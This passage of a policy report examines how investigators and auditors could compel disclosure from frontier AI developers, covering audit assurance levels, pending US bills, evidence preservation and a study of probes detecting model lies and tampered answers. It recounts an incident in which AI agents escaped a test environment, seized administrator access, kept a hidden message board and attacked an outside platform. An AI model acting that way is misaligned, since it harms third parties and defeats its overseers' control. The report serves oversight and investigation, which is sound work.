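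They take a warning from aviation about companies that certify their own work. Boeing had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from managers. They also take from computer security the practice of hiring experts to attack a system, since a checklist covers only the weaknesses its writers thought of.

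Their recommendations on independence come mostly from finance. An auditor should not earn too much of its income from one AI developer, and the person leading an audit should own no shares in the company. Auditors should be free to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. If a company withholds information without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst. A body modelled on the PCAOB would accredit the auditors and inspect their work.

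Brundage and colleagues consider having insurers pay auditors, charging the whole industry a levy, or letting a regulator distribute the money, but find too little evidence to choose. By the end of 2026, they want progress on an alternative to companies choosing and paying their own auditors, which has caused repeated trouble elsewhere.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it:

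| Level | Time and access | What it should catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between written policy and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Careless safety work, selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
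| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, computing records, internal communications | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

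Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level of audit for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level one $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Large developers could easily afford this. The shortage of people is a more serious obstacle. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

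The levels are useful mainly because they separate mistakes from deception. Financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and the public often expects more of them than auditors promise. A first-level AI audit could create the same false confidence if a developer advertised it without explaining what the level meant.

The proposal is weak on independence, however. It requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor only from the third level up, and that level appears very difficult to reach today. For now, developers could keep paying their own auditors, much as Enron did. Several of the proposal's many contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI or could sell such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They are therefore not neutral on whether private auditors would do the job better than officials, though they may be right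 that they would.

Private auditors also lack subpoena power. If a developer refuses to give them a document, they can criticise the company in their report or resign, but they cannot force it to hand the document over. That would still require an investigating body with legal powers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When PCAOB inspectors criticise an audit, they can cite the numbered paragraph of the auditing standard that the firm broke. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no sufficiently detailed, generally accepted audit criteria. Two competent auditors could therefore study the same model and disagree about whether it was safe enough.

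Banks and nuclear plants also have agreed measures of risk. A bank can estimate how much it might lose over a given period, and a nuclear operator can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage. Bennett argues that the lack of such measures in AI makes flexible supervision more attractive than fixed rules. That is reasonable, but the lack of measures also makes capture harder to prove, because critics have no standard for showing that a supervisor was too lenient. Auditors under the DSA have a similar difficulty when judging whether a platform has done enough to protect elections.

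Auditors can also check a company's accounts against outside records. If they doubt a cash balance, they can ask the bank to confirm it. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion supposedly held in two Philippine banks probably did not exist. Ernst & Young had approved its accounts for years. The banks said that Wirecard was not their client and that the account documents were fake. The fraud lasted so long partly because the auditors had relied on documents from other sources instead of confirming the balances directly with a bank.

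An AI auditor often has no comparable third party to ask. A cloud provider's records might show that a large training run took place, but not how the resulting model behaved.

Financial accounts cover a past period, while a safety audit is meant to indicate how a model will behave in the future. Because developers change their systems so often, Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions expire automatically after a significant change. This is sensible, but someone would have to decide which changes are significant, and the developer would usually know about them first.

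The table compares the four existing regimes with the proposal for private AI audits.

| Regime | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner or regulator can compel | What stays secret | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company audit | The audited company; listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB | The company's audit committee | The PCAOB can demand documents and testimony from audit firms, but needs an SEC subpoena for their clients | Clients' names, drafts, and quality-control criticisms fixed within 12 months | The PCAOB inspects auditors; the SEC oversees the PCAOB |
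| US bank examination | Mostly the banks, through fees | The supervisor, though a bank can change its type of licence | All of a bank's records, and testimony from its officers | Nearly all findings and ratings | Government inspectors and Congress, often after a failure |
| UK skilled-person review | The firm under review | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | A report on the regulator's questions, with help from the firm's past and present service providers | Usually the full report | The regulator; Parliament can question the regulator |
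| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform chooses its auditor; national authorities approve researchers | Data, premises and answers for auditors; information, inspections and explanations of algorithms for the Commission | Confidential passages of audit reports | The Commission reads the full reports, but no board like the PCAOB inspects the auditors |
| Frontier AI auditing (proposed) | Undecided; someone other than the developer from level 3 | Undecided; standard terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor | Nothing without a new law; auditors can report a refusal | Sensitive details, with a public summary | A proposed body modelled on the PCAOB |

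## Who should hold the power, and when it may be used

In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several candidates to hold the power to compel disclosure: private auditors with a government licence, a panel of experts, and two kinds of investigation board. Only the board that Senator Edward Markey proposed appears to have subpoena power.

### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a private auditor licensed by the Department of Commerce. They would have to give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models they use only internally. Refusing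 could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

This scheme compels disclosure without a subpoena. If a company refuses an auditor's request, the auditor can refer the refusal to the US attorney general, or to any state attorney general who has signed up for such referrals, and they can sue. If the US attorney general sues, the states' cases have to wait, so an administration could in theory protect a company by filing a weak case and letting it drag on.

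Government officials would get less direct power. The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, who could order an extra assessment after an incident and ask for the auditor's full report and supporting material. Refusing to hand over that material is not on the bill's list of violations that carry a fine. This may be a drafting slip, and the attorney general could probably still ask a court for an order. The under secretary could not summon witnesses and would see only the reports the bill requires and what the auditor had collected.

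Trahan is rewriting the bill. The original would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November she released an outline that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it was not publicly known whether the new version would add a subpoena power.

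Markey's bill would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board could subpoena evidence, study near misses and publish its findings, but it would not regulate anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November, would put a similar board inside CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* mentions rules on that board's access to information, but neither it nor ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* mentions subpoena power.

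The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board that Senator Mark Warner proposes in the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) would mainly design tests and recommend good practice. The bill would also require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release.

| Proposal | Who runs it | Subpoena power | Who could block its use |
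|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints; auditors whom developers hire | None, but auditors can demand records, staff and systems from the largest developers | Attorneys general, by not suing over a refusal |
| Markey's board | Five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Yes, over witnesses and holders of relevant evidence | The president or the Senate, by leaving seats empty |
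| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside CISA | None reported | The board, which needs a majority vote to open a review |
| Warner's board | Members whom the heads of five agencies and departments choose, plus outside experts | None for the board; the NSA gets access to models before release | The attorney general, who enforces the NSA's access |

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January will lapse. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies some openings for bipartisan laws, with uncertain scope and timing.

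### Who should do the asking?

A regulator can act on what it learns. If it discovers that AI agents can escape a test environment, it can order the company to fix the problem. But companies are guarded with an agency that can punish them, and regulators are poorly placed to investigate their own mistakes. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB named the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing factor, a finding the FAA might not have made about itself.

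The choice of department matters too. The FRONTIER Act relies on Commerce, which also promotes American business. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and perhaps it had, but a company under investigation by the new under secretary might well try the same approach.

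Licensed private auditors would know a company before anything went wrong, unlike an investigation board. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would license only auditors that show they are independent of the AI industry. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the auditors were independent in practice. These precautions are sensible, but only a handful of companies would meet the spending threshold, so an auditor that lost one client could lose much of its income.

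An industry-funded body could work like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Most firms that deal with the public must join and pay its fees. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members and their staff, and can expel those that refuse, but it cannot subpoena outsiders.

For AI, Congress would have to make membership compulsory, or a developer could leave to avoid difficult questions. The small number of developers would be a problem here too. If five of them shared the cost equally, each would provide 20% of the budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to its supervisor before the bank failed. An inquiry into the July breach would also have needed records from Hugging Face, which would probably not have been a member.

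Congressional committees already have subpoena power and could use it immediately. But they have few staff who can interpret a transcript, their members face reelection, and they compete with one another over jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to assess the causes of incidents quickly through its members' contacts in industry and government. However, a caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, so companies could refuse to answer its questions.

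A separate investigation board with subpoena power seems the best choice for serious incidents. It could question regulators, auditors and victims as well as the developer, and companies would have less to fear from answering it. Markey's board would also have to examine failures of government oversight. But as with the NTSB, nobody would have to follow such a board's advice, so a regulator would still have to turn its findings into requirements.

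### Appointments, money and staff

SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint the five members of Markey's proposed board and the Senate would confirm them. This is slower than letting a cabinet secretary pick an official, as the FRONTIER Act does, but it gives the members some independence. The FRONTIER Act sets no term for its under secretary and no conditions for dismissal.

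Fixed terms may not protect board members much. A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended legal protections against dismissal for officials at independent agencies, so a president can probably replace a board that embarrasses him. Congress could discourage this by requiring the president to explain a dismissal in writing and requiring the staff to finish and publish any investigation the board had already opened.

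Unusually, Warner's bill would have the board itself vote on a replacement when a member's term ends or a seat falls empty. This would make it harder for a new administration to pack the board, but a faction that won control could keep it.

The outside experts on Warner's board would include people who work with AI developers. Members would have to disclose their financial ties publicly, and could not vote on matters from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". This rule would stop members from voting on their own company's model, but might not stop them from studying a competitor's failures, where the benefit is less direct. CISA's 2023 draft for a cyber board addressed conflicts of interest by having outside members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which seems weaker still, since they would keep their jobs.

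No rule will remove these conflicts completely, because people who understand frontier models often move between government and the private sector, as cybersecurity experts do (Washington Times, 2024, on cybersecurity experts). For a body with subpoena power, full-time investigators who sell their shares before they start would be safer than part-time members from industry. The body could still borrow engineers from companies for particular tasks, as the NTSB does.

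Good investigators will also cost money. The FRONTIER Act authorises no budget for the under secretary's office and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers. An earlier draft by the same two representatives authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing office in the Commerce Department, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft also let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows.

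A levy on developers would spare taxpayers the expense. Congress should set the levy by formula, so that companies cannot threaten to withhold money during an inquiry, and direct it into a fund that the board does not have to renegotiate every year. Secondments could help fill some posts, though a specialist seconded from a developer should not investigate that developer. One of the bills introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would bring specialists from universities, national laboratories and private companies into CISA in this way.

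### What should open an inquiry?

The July breach is a hard test for any trigger because the company with the evidence did not know for a week that it had anything to report. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, cited that delay as a reason not to rely on companies to report on themselves.

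Several bills rely on developers to report incidents, and the wording of each bill determines which incidents they must report. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face helped inspire the bill, but the bill probably would not have covered it, because the attack began inside a test and mostly involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Warner's 21-day rule would not have covered the research model either, because it was not meant for release.

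The FRONTIER Act does better because it lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, and it has no general exception for tests. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 23 July.

It might even have been due earlier. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that was a loss of control, the deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could have replied that it had not lost control because it could stop the run at any time. The bill does not define "loss of control", and Congress should define it before a company's lawyers have to decide what it means.

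A report would lead to an inquiry only if the under secretary ordered an extra assessment, which a private auditor would then carry out. Three days would hardly have been enough to prevent the attack, but a call from Washington on 8 July might have led OpenAI to reconsider the cyber evaluations it had restarted the day before.

Fixed schedules don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but a report may not fall due when it is needed. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages by 12 May, 60 days before the attack. The FRONTIER Act requires an auditor's report at least every six months. If the due date were unrelated to events at OpenAI, the chance of it falling within those 60 days would have been about one in three. The auditor would also have had to look at the right test. Auditors would monitor the company between reports, which improves the chance of finding the problem, but OpenAI's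 own leaders did not understand the importance of the message board when they heard about it.

An official with the power to act on reasonable suspicion could in principle have acted before the attack, but only people inside OpenAI had grounds for suspicion. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. A worried employee could have used that route, but the Act would not protect them from being fired for it. Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has been in a House committee since May 2025, and the committee has not yet met to debate and amend it.

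Once Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, a board that investigates attacks could have opened an inquiry the same day, before anyone knew who was responsible. It could have asked each major developer to search its logs for connections to Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The law would have to let the board act on reasonable suspicion about an event, without requiring suspicion of a particular company. OpenAI found its own link within four days, so the board would have gained little time in this case. It would gain much more if a developer found such a link and kept quiet.

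Markey's board could probably have taken this route, although his bill gives particular weight to critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether a platform for AI models qualifies. The ROOT CAUSE board could have voted to review the breach under its published criteria for choosing incidents. But if that board has no subpoena power, it could only have asked developers to check.

Congress should probably combine the triggers. Regular audits could help outsiders spot weak controls early. Developers should have to report whenever a model gains access it was not supposed to have, including inside a company's own systems. The board should also be able to act on a victim's complaint or an employee's warning, without waiting for the developer to agree that something went wrong.

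### Political misuse

The power to demand a company's internal messages appeals to politicians of every party. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to ask for records of their contacts with the Biden administration over alleged censorship of AI products. The letters were requests, but a House committee chairman can usually issue a subpoena without the minority's consent.

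Congress can fairly ask whether the government had pressed companies to censor their products, but Jordan's letters also asked private companies for material that might embarrass the previous administration. A Democratic chairman could use the same method on companies close to Trump. On the night of the midterm elections, a user on X suggested televised trials for technology executives. According to Lau and colleagues, Markey replied that people would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". He was presumably joking, but an executive who read it might reasonably want some safeguards. Markey's own bill would provide one by giving investigations to a board on which he would have no vote.

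The ROOT CAUSE Act requires a majority vote of the board before a review can open, which prevents a single chairman from pursuing a grudge. The vote offers less protection if one party holds the majority. Congress could strengthen the check by requiring at least one vote from a member recommended by the other party, but a party friendly to a company could then block a justified inquiry. A reasonable compromise would let a simple majority open an inquiry after a confirmed break-in and require the cross-party vote when the board acts on suspicion alone.

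The board should also have to state in writing which event or risk it is investigating and why it needs each kind of record. The EU already requires its officials to state the purpose of a request. A written purpose would help a judge reject irrelevant demands, such as one for employees' political donations in an inquiry into a faulty test environment. Published criteria for choosing cases would help outsiders notice if the board investigated only companies that the president disliked.

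Time limits are useful for similar reasons. The FRONTIER Act sets some good ones for the commerce secretary's power to suspend a dangerous model. A provisional suspension lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new written finding. Congress could adapt this for investigations by requiring the board to vote again and give reasons every six months or so if it wanted to keep demanding records. Shorter periods would be a mistake because a reluctant company could stall until the board's authority lapsed. The Hugging Face investigators took about four weeks with a mostly willing company.

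Finally, a company should be able to ask a court to narrow or cancel a demand. American agencies generally need a court's help to enforce a subpoena anyway. Because these challenges could delay disclosure, courts should have a deadline for setting a timetable. The FRONTIER Act gives them ten days to do so for challenges to a suspension, and the same rule would suit disputes over evidence.

### The case against a new body

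Cost is the weakest objection to a new body. It would cost $300 million over three years at the earlier draft's figure of $100 million a year. Five developers that only just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold would together spend at least $50 billion on AI in that time, so the body would cost them at most 0.6% of their AI spending.

The objection about time is more serious. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors. The largest developers then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an auditor. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and everyone met the deadlines, some developers might not have an auditor until the middle of 2028. A board without a licensing scheme could start sooner, but it would still have to find members, investigators and a secure building. The FTC and California's attorney general are already using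 their existing powers.

Congress could reduce the delay by letting the new board borrow staff from existing agencies and by requiring developers to preserve records from the day the law passes. It could also give an existing agency the subpoena power for AI incidents until the board is ready. Unless AI safety is about to become less important, the delay is a reason to start setting up the board early.

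Companies also complain about duplicated demands, with some justification. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had to answer California's attorney general, the FTC and the European Commission about overlapping events. A fourth set of questions would take more time from the same engineers who need to fix the problem. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues more broadly against overlapping rules. Broadband Breakfast reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and concerns state laws in general, so it is a weak argument against one investigation board.

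Even a single national rulebook would not end the duplication. The original FRONTIER Act leaves laws that apply to all businesses in place, so California's subpoena to OpenAI could probably continue. It would be better for the board to collect the technical evidence once and share it with other authorities. That would save the company work, but a company that answered the board's questions would in effect be answering the FTC's too, which would remove the advantage of a board that cannot punish anyone. As a compromise, the board could share logs and other records that existed before the inquiry, but not interviews with its staff.

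The last objection is that giving another body copies of sensitive files creates another place from which someone could leak or steal them. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer require the outside firm that checks its safety framework each year to read material on the developer's premises, and lets the developer restrict the firm's copying and note-taking. These restrictions would reduce the risk of a leak, but they would have made the Hugging Face investigation close to impossible, because Wijk and colleagues needed AI agents to search the records and nobody could have done that work by hand.

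## What to demand: documents, logs and access to models

At the start of an inquiry, an investigating body usually cannot name the records it needs. It may know that an agent escaped its test environment, but not which logs the developer keeps, what the staff call them, or how soon the developer deletes them. Demanding "all relevant documents" lets the developer decide what is relevant, while demanding only the files the body has heard of will miss the rest. The body should therefore order the developer to preserve evidence, get an index of what exists, request particular records from the index, and then test the model.

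### Preserve first, then find out what exists

A preservation order requires a company to stop deleting or changing records that may matter. The body needs to know very little to write one, and it should do so at once.

In the Hugging Face case, agents had administrator permissions by 19 July on the machines that ran their main message board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, but could not rule it out. Many transcripts also had small gaps, often because the agent's container, the sealed software environment it worked in, had reset and wiped the most recent part of the record. An order not to delete anything would have prevented neither problem. A better order would require the company to copy the records within a day or so to storage that its agents cannot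 reach.

The order should also cover things that nobody would normally call documents:

- the weights of every model involved, including any the company has withdrawn
- checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training
- the training data and the code that scored the model's behaviour
- a working copy of the test environment
- staff chat that deletes itself after a set time.

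An encrypted model, such as the one OpenAI stored after the attack, can be used only while someone has the key, so the order should also cover keys.

The body could limit the cost and the risk to users' privacy by starting with a broad order lasting two or three weeks and narrowing it when the index arrives.

The index should list every model, training run, evaluation and log system in a given period. For each log system, it should state who runs the system, what it records and when it deletes old entries. The list of models should include unreleased ones and versions without safeguards. Otherwise officials would have to ask about things they don't know exist, a problem Kwon and Casper described.

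The index needs to define log systems by what they can do, because engineers may otherwise overlook an important one. The July message board was a folder in the cache of Artifactory, the service that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI's copy of that part of the cache held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of files that agents had sent one another. An engineer asked to list the company's messaging systems would have had no reason to include the folder. A request for every place where agents could leave data would have covered it, along with another board that agents had started elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours earlier. The index should also list the outside services that agents could reach, because some agents exchanged files through them.

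Once the body has the index, it can ask for particular records, and it should also ask how the company searched for them. OpenAI put together its first set of about 285 transcripts by looking for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address and the vulnerabilities the agents used. The later set of 1,196 came from a single search for the message board's folder name. The first search looks broader because its list of indicators included that folder too, so the investigators could not have learned from the list how much was missing. The body should therefore ask for the exact search, the number of records that matched it, and any that the company then left out.

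Format matters as well. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues worked out approximate times on their second visit and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. With an index of what the logs recorded, they could have raised the problem on the first day.

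### What each kind of record can prove

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence for reviewing whether a company follows its own safety rules into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four types to internal auditors, who check a company's controls and report to its board. The types are just as useful for an outside body deciding what to demand.

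| Type | Examples | What it can prove | Risk if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Who had authority, and what the company intended to do | Low, mainly to the company's reputation |
| Procedural | Operating procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Whether a safeguard was well designed | Moderate, because attackers could learn how to get round the safeguard |
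| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Whether staff followed the procedures | Medium to high, because it shows where controls fail in practice |
| Technical | Model weights, raw logs, evaluation results, infrastructure settings | What the model and its safeguards did | Highest, because stolen weights could enable catastrophic harm |

An inquiry into the alert that OpenAI received on 27 June would need the organisation chart, to show who could stop the run; the written procedure, to show what the on-call staff should have done; their messages, to show what they advised; and the transcripts, to show what the agents were doing at the time. With only the chart and the procedure, investigators could judge whether OpenAI had a good plan but not whether anyone followed it. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers breached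 in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but had failed to fix a known vulnerability.

Procedural information can still be enough to answer a narrow question. METR reviewed OpenAI's test of whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, to reach dangerous levels of ability. METR made its recommendations from the written method alone. Such a review can find flaws in a test's design, but it cannot show whether the company ran the test properly.

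A company can limit how investigators use technical information without withholding it. OpenAI let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate, to look for signs of scheming. Gomez and colleagues also suggest isolated rooms and monitored sessions, but they wrote for companies that decide for themselves how much to show their auditors. When a record is sensitive, a body with legal powers should inspect it more carefully but seldom go without it.

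People also disagree about which information is most sensitive. METR (2026), in its security rules, puts developers' internal incidents and release dates in its most protected category, together with model architectures and training processes, and puts test results and hidden reasoning text from private models one category lower. Gomez and colleagues class incident records as less sensitive than test results. METR's order makes sense for an organisation that depends on developers' trust. A public body should care more about what a leak would let someone do, and by that standard an embarrassing incident report is much less dangerous than a set of weights.

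### What a root-cause inquiry needs

In July 2026, shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR set out what independent researchers would need to find the causes of a serious incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they should be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
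- read complete transcripts, or use the environments, to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training
- for the most thorough inquiries, retrain the model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

The Hugging Face investigators could describe the agents' reasoning in detail but could not trace it to its source, because they had neither the main model nor the training data.

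Running the model helps investigators tell whether it caused harm by mistake or intentionally. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, calls this work "model forensics". The aim is either to clear the model, by showing that it caused harm because it lacked some ability, or to build a strong case that it caused the harm intentionally. Because the test could clear the model, a developer that believes its model made an innocent mistake should want it too.

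To check how often OpenAI's training rewarded cheating, outsiders could give a classifier a written description of the behaviour and run it on the training records. The classifier would make errors, so people would need to read a sample of its results.

Retraining experiments, called ablations, come closest to showing a cause. If a model retrained without certain tasks no longer attacks third parties, those tasks probably contributed to the attacks. Retraining a frontier model from scratch would be extremely expensive, but investigators could resume training from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared, if the company kept one. They could also use a smaller model, though the evidence would be weaker.

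METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A body could not investigate every incident in full, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report* alone documented 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It would be sensible to ask for transcripts and interviews first, and to order retraining only when the incident is serious and the other evidence leaves the cause in doubt.

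### How much access to a model is enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access, which only lets auditors query a model. Later work gave them some support. In one exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, and a team that could only query it did not. But companies resist each increase in access to their models' internals, so a body that compels disclosure also needs to know how much access it needs.

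Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in November 2026 by simulating three audits. For each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

The first audit measured unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes. The probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. If a classifier approved 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the difference would be 0.15. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

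The second audit tested 1,500 more classifiers for manipulation. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues made the switch hard to spot by choosing the most similar query that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The third audit used the probe to look for lies by four large language models whose weights are public: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Users had asked the models whether statements were true, and the models had been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got the same statement right when not told to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions.

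The table shows how much each resource helped. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. In the manipulation and lie audits, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | Seeing more of the model | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large | Cut it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
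| Manipulated answers | Raised the score from about 0.50 by 0.08 with the number behind the yes-or-no answer, then 0.06 with the last hidden layer, almost nothing with the middle one and 0.05 with the first | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped, except for the smallest probes |
| Lies | Raised the score by 0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Raised it by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Raised it by at most 0.035 when data was plentiful |

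Looking inside the model added little to the fairness audit. The fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. A body checking for discrimination could accept black-box access and demand a large number of queries.

In the lie audit, more data could replace some of the access to the model. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, 0.98. The trade-off between data and access depended on the model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

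No such trade was possible in the manipulation audit as long as the probe used only yes-or-no answers. If an auditor asks about one loan applicant and the developer returns the model's answer for another, "Refused" is plausible for either and doesn't show which application the model processed. The auditor would already have to know how the model treats each applicant to notice the switch. The hidden layers help because they carry traces of the input, and the first layer probably helps because it retains details that later layers have lost. If the first layer reflects a high income and the applicant's income is low, the auditor can tell that something is wrong.

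Even with these gains, the average score is only about 0.69, though that average includes probes with very little data. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a developer could fake the internal values, although a consistent fake is harder to produce than a changed answer. Investigators who can run the right model on a machine the developer does not control could simply enter the query and read the answer themselves.

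These results carry over to frontier models only in part. Goyal and colleagues trained the small classifiers on artificial data, and each had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters. A bare yes or no reveals nothing whatever the model's size, but a language model's reply contains far more information, so an answer to the wrong question would usually be obvious. A frontier developer under inquiry would be more likely to answer the right question with a safer model than the one under investigation, which the experiments did not test.

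The lie audit used much larger models, but its probes did badly on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intention. When models changed their neutral-condition answers under similar pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the first kind.

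This is discouraging for anyone hoping to run a ready-made lie detector over an incident's transcripts. Nobody had told the agents in July to deceive a grader, so a probe trained on lies that models were instructed to tell might well miss what they did. Investigators with access to the model could generate examples that more closely resemble the incident and train a probe on those, but they would still need people to decide which examples were deceptive. Goyal and colleagues' charts of the trade-offs also show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results.

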